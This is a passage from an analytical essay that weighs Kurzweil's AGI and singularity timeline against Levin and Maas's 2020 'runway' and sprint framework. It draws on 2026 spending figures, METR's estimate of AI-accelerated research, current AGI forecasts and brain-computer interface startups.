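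If Levin's faster rate held, a dollar would buy a million times as much computing by about 2044 as it did in 2024, roughly on Kurzweil's schedule for the singularity. At the slower rate, this would take until 2050 or 2051. The small difference between the rates therefore determines whether cheaper hardware alone could provide a millionfold increase by Kurzweil's date. Neither rate implies a date for AGI.

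Ferguson only assumes that the trend will continue, and he lists nine constraints on the AI race. They include training data, chip factories, lithography machines, electricity, public opposition and the difficulty of financing up to $9 trillion of investment over five years. Several of these could limit how many chips a company can obtain or run, however much computing each dollar buys. Ferguson does not attribute any of the list to Levin.

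### Articles and talks

Levin's commentary has appeared in *The Wall Street Journal*, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*, according to Yorktown Institute and St John's College, Cambridge. Singularity University also lists *The Washington Post*. None of the three sources gives titles, and "commentary" could mean remarks to reporters as well as articles he wrote. No AGI forecast by Levin has turned up in these outlets. The Free Press has a contributor page for him, but no article by him has turned up there. A dated forecast could still exist in any of these publications.

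The fullest record of Levin's recent views is Catholic Futurist's *Can the Pope stop the AI arms race?*, a podcast episode apparently recorded in late 2025. He appeared with a bioethicist and a member of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. When the host asked who was ahead in developing AGI, Levin said the United States was, by "something very roughly like six to twelve months". He was estimating how long Chinese labs took to replicate capabilities that American labs had already released, not when AGI would arrive.

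He also said an arms race towards AGI was already under way, and thought it unrealistic to expect the United States and China to halt it completely. This is a big change from 2020, when he and Maas saw little sign that either country feared a surprise from the other. He might have shortened his own timeline in between, but states can race for something still decades away, and he did not say that his timeline had changed or that the field had reached the runway.

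He wanted the two countries to agree at least on banning the most reckless ways of developing AGI, and mentioned a call for a treaty on such red lines by the end of 2026. He compared these methods to making viruses deadlier for research on an open bench without gloves or a mask, which would appall even people who support that research. Such a ban would be worth having soon on almost any timeline, so his urgency about it is poor evidence of when he expects AGI.

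Two of his other remarks on Catholic Futurist concern the pace of progress. In the first, he said that in early 2022 his mother's doctors treated her lymphoma with an experimental regimen that few other oncologists knew about, and it worked. By the time of the recording, he said, the free version of GPT-5 would recommend it to anyone who typed in the same clinical history. He was clearly impressed that this had taken only three years, though it shows how fast AI can spread existing knowledge rather than how soon it will match people at everything.

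The second was that developers grow an AI system more than they design it, and do not know everything it can do even when they release it. If so, they could have trouble recognising AGI after building it, let alone predicting the year it would arrive.

Levin may have been more specific in his online talk for St John's College, Cambridge, in March 2026. The college promised predictions in its notice for the talk but did not say whether they would include a date for AGI.

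## How both accounts stand against events up to late 2026

Kurzweil predicts dates based on a long trend in the price of computing. Levin and Maas make a conditional prediction that AGI will come within several years once scientists have mapped the remaining problems and somebody pays for the engineering. The two accounts are compatible if the runway, the period when funding can produce AGI this quickly, began in the 2020s, but they conflict if AGI still depends on basic discoveries that funding cannot speed up.

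By the paper's figures, a sprint had to start by the middle of 2026 to produce AGI by the end of 2029. That date has passed, so Kurzweil can be right about 2029 only if the field is already on the runway, or if there is a sprint in which AI does much of the research. Such a sprint could be faster than the Manhattan Project, and the paper's historical examples don't show how long it would take.

### Private spending

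Levin and Maas thought that a sprint, at about $80 billion a year, was "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". This claim has aged worse than any other in the paper. Five companies plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. The US economy has grown since 2020, so a sprint at 0.4% of GDP would now cost roughly $130 billion a year. Four of the five companies each plan to spend more than that.

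However, these sums pay for data centres, chips and other infrastructure, and the published totals do not separate research towards AGI from serving customers. Much of the new capacity presumably serves customers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported strong demand for AI in the latest results from Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. About 16% of the $828 billion would have to go to research to match a sprint at today's GDP. That seems plausible, but the money would be spread over rival companies that duplicate each other's work, whereas the Manhattan Project was a single programme.

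Anthropic's accounts give a rough check. The company, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its operating costs therefore exceeded $17 billion that quarter, or more than $68 billion a year at that rate. This includes the cost of serving customers, but it is still far more than any lab had in 2020, when the paper counted the labs' modest funding as evidence against the runway.

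Levin and Maas also described a sprint in relative terms, as having ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. If "existing projects" is taken to mean the five companies' investment plans, even ten times their resources would be about $8 trillion a year, around a quarter of US GDP. No government could spend that in peacetime. Levin and Maas assumed that a state could overtake the private sector by greatly outspending it. If private companies are already spending on this scale, a government could speed up development much less by spending more.

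The companies may not be able to keep spending at this rate. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations generated in cash. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in a day, partly because of fears about the spending. Several banks still expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

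### Government programmes

No government appears to have begun a sprint to AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but the commission only advises Congress. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research, using the Department of Energy's data and supercomputers. It fits the paper's description of a government turning more nationalistic about AI better than the definition of a sprint.

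China does not seem to have started one either. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026. In August 2026 the group counted this as a miss, since it would probably have heard of such a move by then. A secret project remains possible, but it would need an enormous number of chips.

Metaculus forecasters have been estimating when a state-scale AGI project will launch since the month before the paper's date, August 2020 (Anthony, 2020, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*). Their estimate was November 2027 in October 2025 and had moved to February 2028 by the second half of 2026. The question was still open then, which suggests that the Genesis Mission did not count. They also gave an 87% chance that the group that first develops AGI will belong to a for-profit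 corporation, and an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project. Only about a hundred people answered each question, but their answers fit the spending figures in indicating that any sprint toward AGI is private.

### Whether money can now buy progress

Spending is only indirect evidence. Whether more money now speeds up progress towards AGI matters more, and several of the paper's signals on that question look much stronger than in 2020.

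Developers can pursue at least four approaches in parallel. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists pretraining (learning from huge amounts of data), reinforcement learning (practice with rewards), giving a model more computing time per answer, and software that lets it work as an agent. In March 2025 Todd argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Researchers can also estimate what more computing will achieve. The AI Futures Project uses a model in which every tenfold increase in effective training computing adds the same number of points to an index of AI capability. However, the model only relates inputs to test scores, and nobody knows which score would amount to AGI.

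The labs' most visible route to AGI is to automate AI research, and Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its research and development AI can do. This could undermine the paper's distinction between computers, which money can buy, and discoveries, which it can't. If an AI can do a researcher's job, buying more computers adds more researchers. But the distinction would still hold if each breakthrough depends on the one before it, because even a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

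### AI speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its measure, which combines scores from many tests, had risen about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

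METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, that AI alone makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

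The 80% is a subjective guess, and METR stressed that it is uncertain. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the detailed evidence. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, so the result is strong evidence about well-specified technical work, which is one part of AGI. It is much weaker evidence about expert judgement in every field, which Kurzweil's recent definition requires.

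According to the AI Futures Project, an early test of judgement by P-Zero Research found Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about level with human experts at "research taste", the ability to tell which lines of research are worth pursuing. The result is impressive and bears directly on whether AI can replace AI researchers, but P-Zero also used tasks with verifiable answers.

### Software, and what still holds models back

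METR also measures how long a software task an AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on this measure, but it is unclear how long a task AI would have to complete to show that it could replace programmers altogether. In August the project therefore gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

Estimates of that speed-up differ a lot. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, settled on a factor of two. He assumed that the amount above one doubles every five months, and that AI could replace a company's human programmers once the factor reached about 20.

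The projected date depends on the starting point. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which from August 2026 gives May 2028. Starting from METR's lowest figure, an excess of 0.04, takes almost nine doublings and gives the spring of 2030. Both dates are illustrations, not forecasts by the group. Only the first comes before Kurzweil's deadline, and an AI that replaced every programmer could still fall short of AGI in other fields.

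Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suggested in August that "epistemics and alignment" might become the bottleneck, meaning how well models judge what is true and whether they do what people want. He thinks problems with both have already reduced the benefit programmers get from AI. These problems would matter even more in work where answers are hard to check, so they are the best reason in the group's own analysis to doubt that fast progress in coding will soon extend to everything else.

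### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree about AGI by more than twenty years, even in 2026.

| Source | When the forecast was made | What AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | Be good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
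| Metaculus | July to October 2026 | Meet the site's criteria for "general AI" | Median of November 2030 |
| LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters | April to May 2026 | Beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |

The LEAP figures come from Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be graded. Lee also discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining AGI.

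Different definitions cannot explain the gap between 2027 and 2050. Beating top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, harder than the LEAP test, yet Lifland and his colleagues expect it decades sooner. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although they want companies to do so. The LEAP panel and the Metaculus forecasters both answered before METR's report on Anthropic.

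The Metaculus median implies a less than 50% chance that general AI arrives by the end of 2029. But according to Longterm Wiki, the question requires a system to pass a hard Turing test, score high on tests of knowledge and coding, and also have robotics skills. So AGI in the cognitive sense used by Kurzweil and by Levin and Maas could come earlier. The Metaculus range, March 2028 to October 2036, includes 2029.

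The AI Futures Project's forecasts also move quickly. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026. In August the group judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November it put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of that scenario, chiefly because of the METR report. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but a date that depends so much on one partly secret study could easily move again.

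### Brain-computer interfaces

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 requires both AGI and people connecting their brains to computers, so even AGI in 2027 would confirm only the first part. Brain-computer devices are still at an early stage. Neuralink had put implants into roughly a dozen people by September 2026, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). That is up from two in October 2024, but the implants still do much the same job.

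The startup in the headline is Subsense, which Levin also advises and which Kurzweil joined as an adviser that month. Subsense wants people to inhale nanoparticles that travel to the brain, where magnetic coils in a cap would use them to read and stimulate neurons. This is close to the surgery-free link that Kurzweil predicts. So far the company has raised $27 million, shown a cap that does not work and begun experiments on mice. Chowdhry (2026), in *Subsense*, reports that it is aiming first at diseases such as Parkinson's and only later at a consumer product. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that another company, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound.

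A technique still being tested in mice is unlikely to be extending healthy people's minds by about 2032. The links would have to be in use by then for cheaper computing alone to achieve the rest by 2045.

Superhuman AI might still change the pace. Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first weakly general AI is September 2027, and they expect superintelligence about 28 months later. That would be early 2030, leaving fifteen years for work on the brain. The few who answered a question about the economy expected world output to be growing by about 7% a year five years after AGI. That is more than double the usual rate, but lower than one would expect if intelligence were the only limit on progress in the physical world.

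### The case for each account

Kurzweil's best argument is that people who expected slower progress than he did have mostly been wrong. Todd compared forecasts with the last 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. The LEAP panel draws on two of the groups that underestimated progress. That is a good reason to discount its 2050 median, although 18 months of test results cannot show when AGI will arrive.

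Kurzweil's trend explains only part of the growth in computing. At his 16-month doubling time, a dollar buys about 68% more computing each year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. If all of that money bought computing at Kurzweil's rate, the amount bought would have roughly tripled, and extra spending would account for slightly more of the increase than cheaper hardware. His curve does not cover spending, which cannot grow at 84% a year for long. He could reply that falling prices made such investments worthwhile.

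The 2020 paper's caution was reasonable given the evidence at the time, when the labs did not behave as if AGI were only an engineering problem. Levin and Maas also did not predict that AGI was far away. Later events support some of their doubts about simply making GPT-3 bigger, since developers also came to rely on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents.

It is harder to say whether they ranked the scenarios correctly. In a footnote, they allowed that scaling up would raise some theoretical problems, but ones that many well-paid computer scientists could be expected to solve. The field may already have been on the runway in 2020 if reinforcement learning and agents were problems of that kind, but if they were basic discoveries, it reached the runway later or hasn't reached it yet. Both readings fit what has happened so far, and a government that had spent $80 billion a year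 from 2020 on larger versions of GPT-3 might have got AGI early or wasted most of the money.
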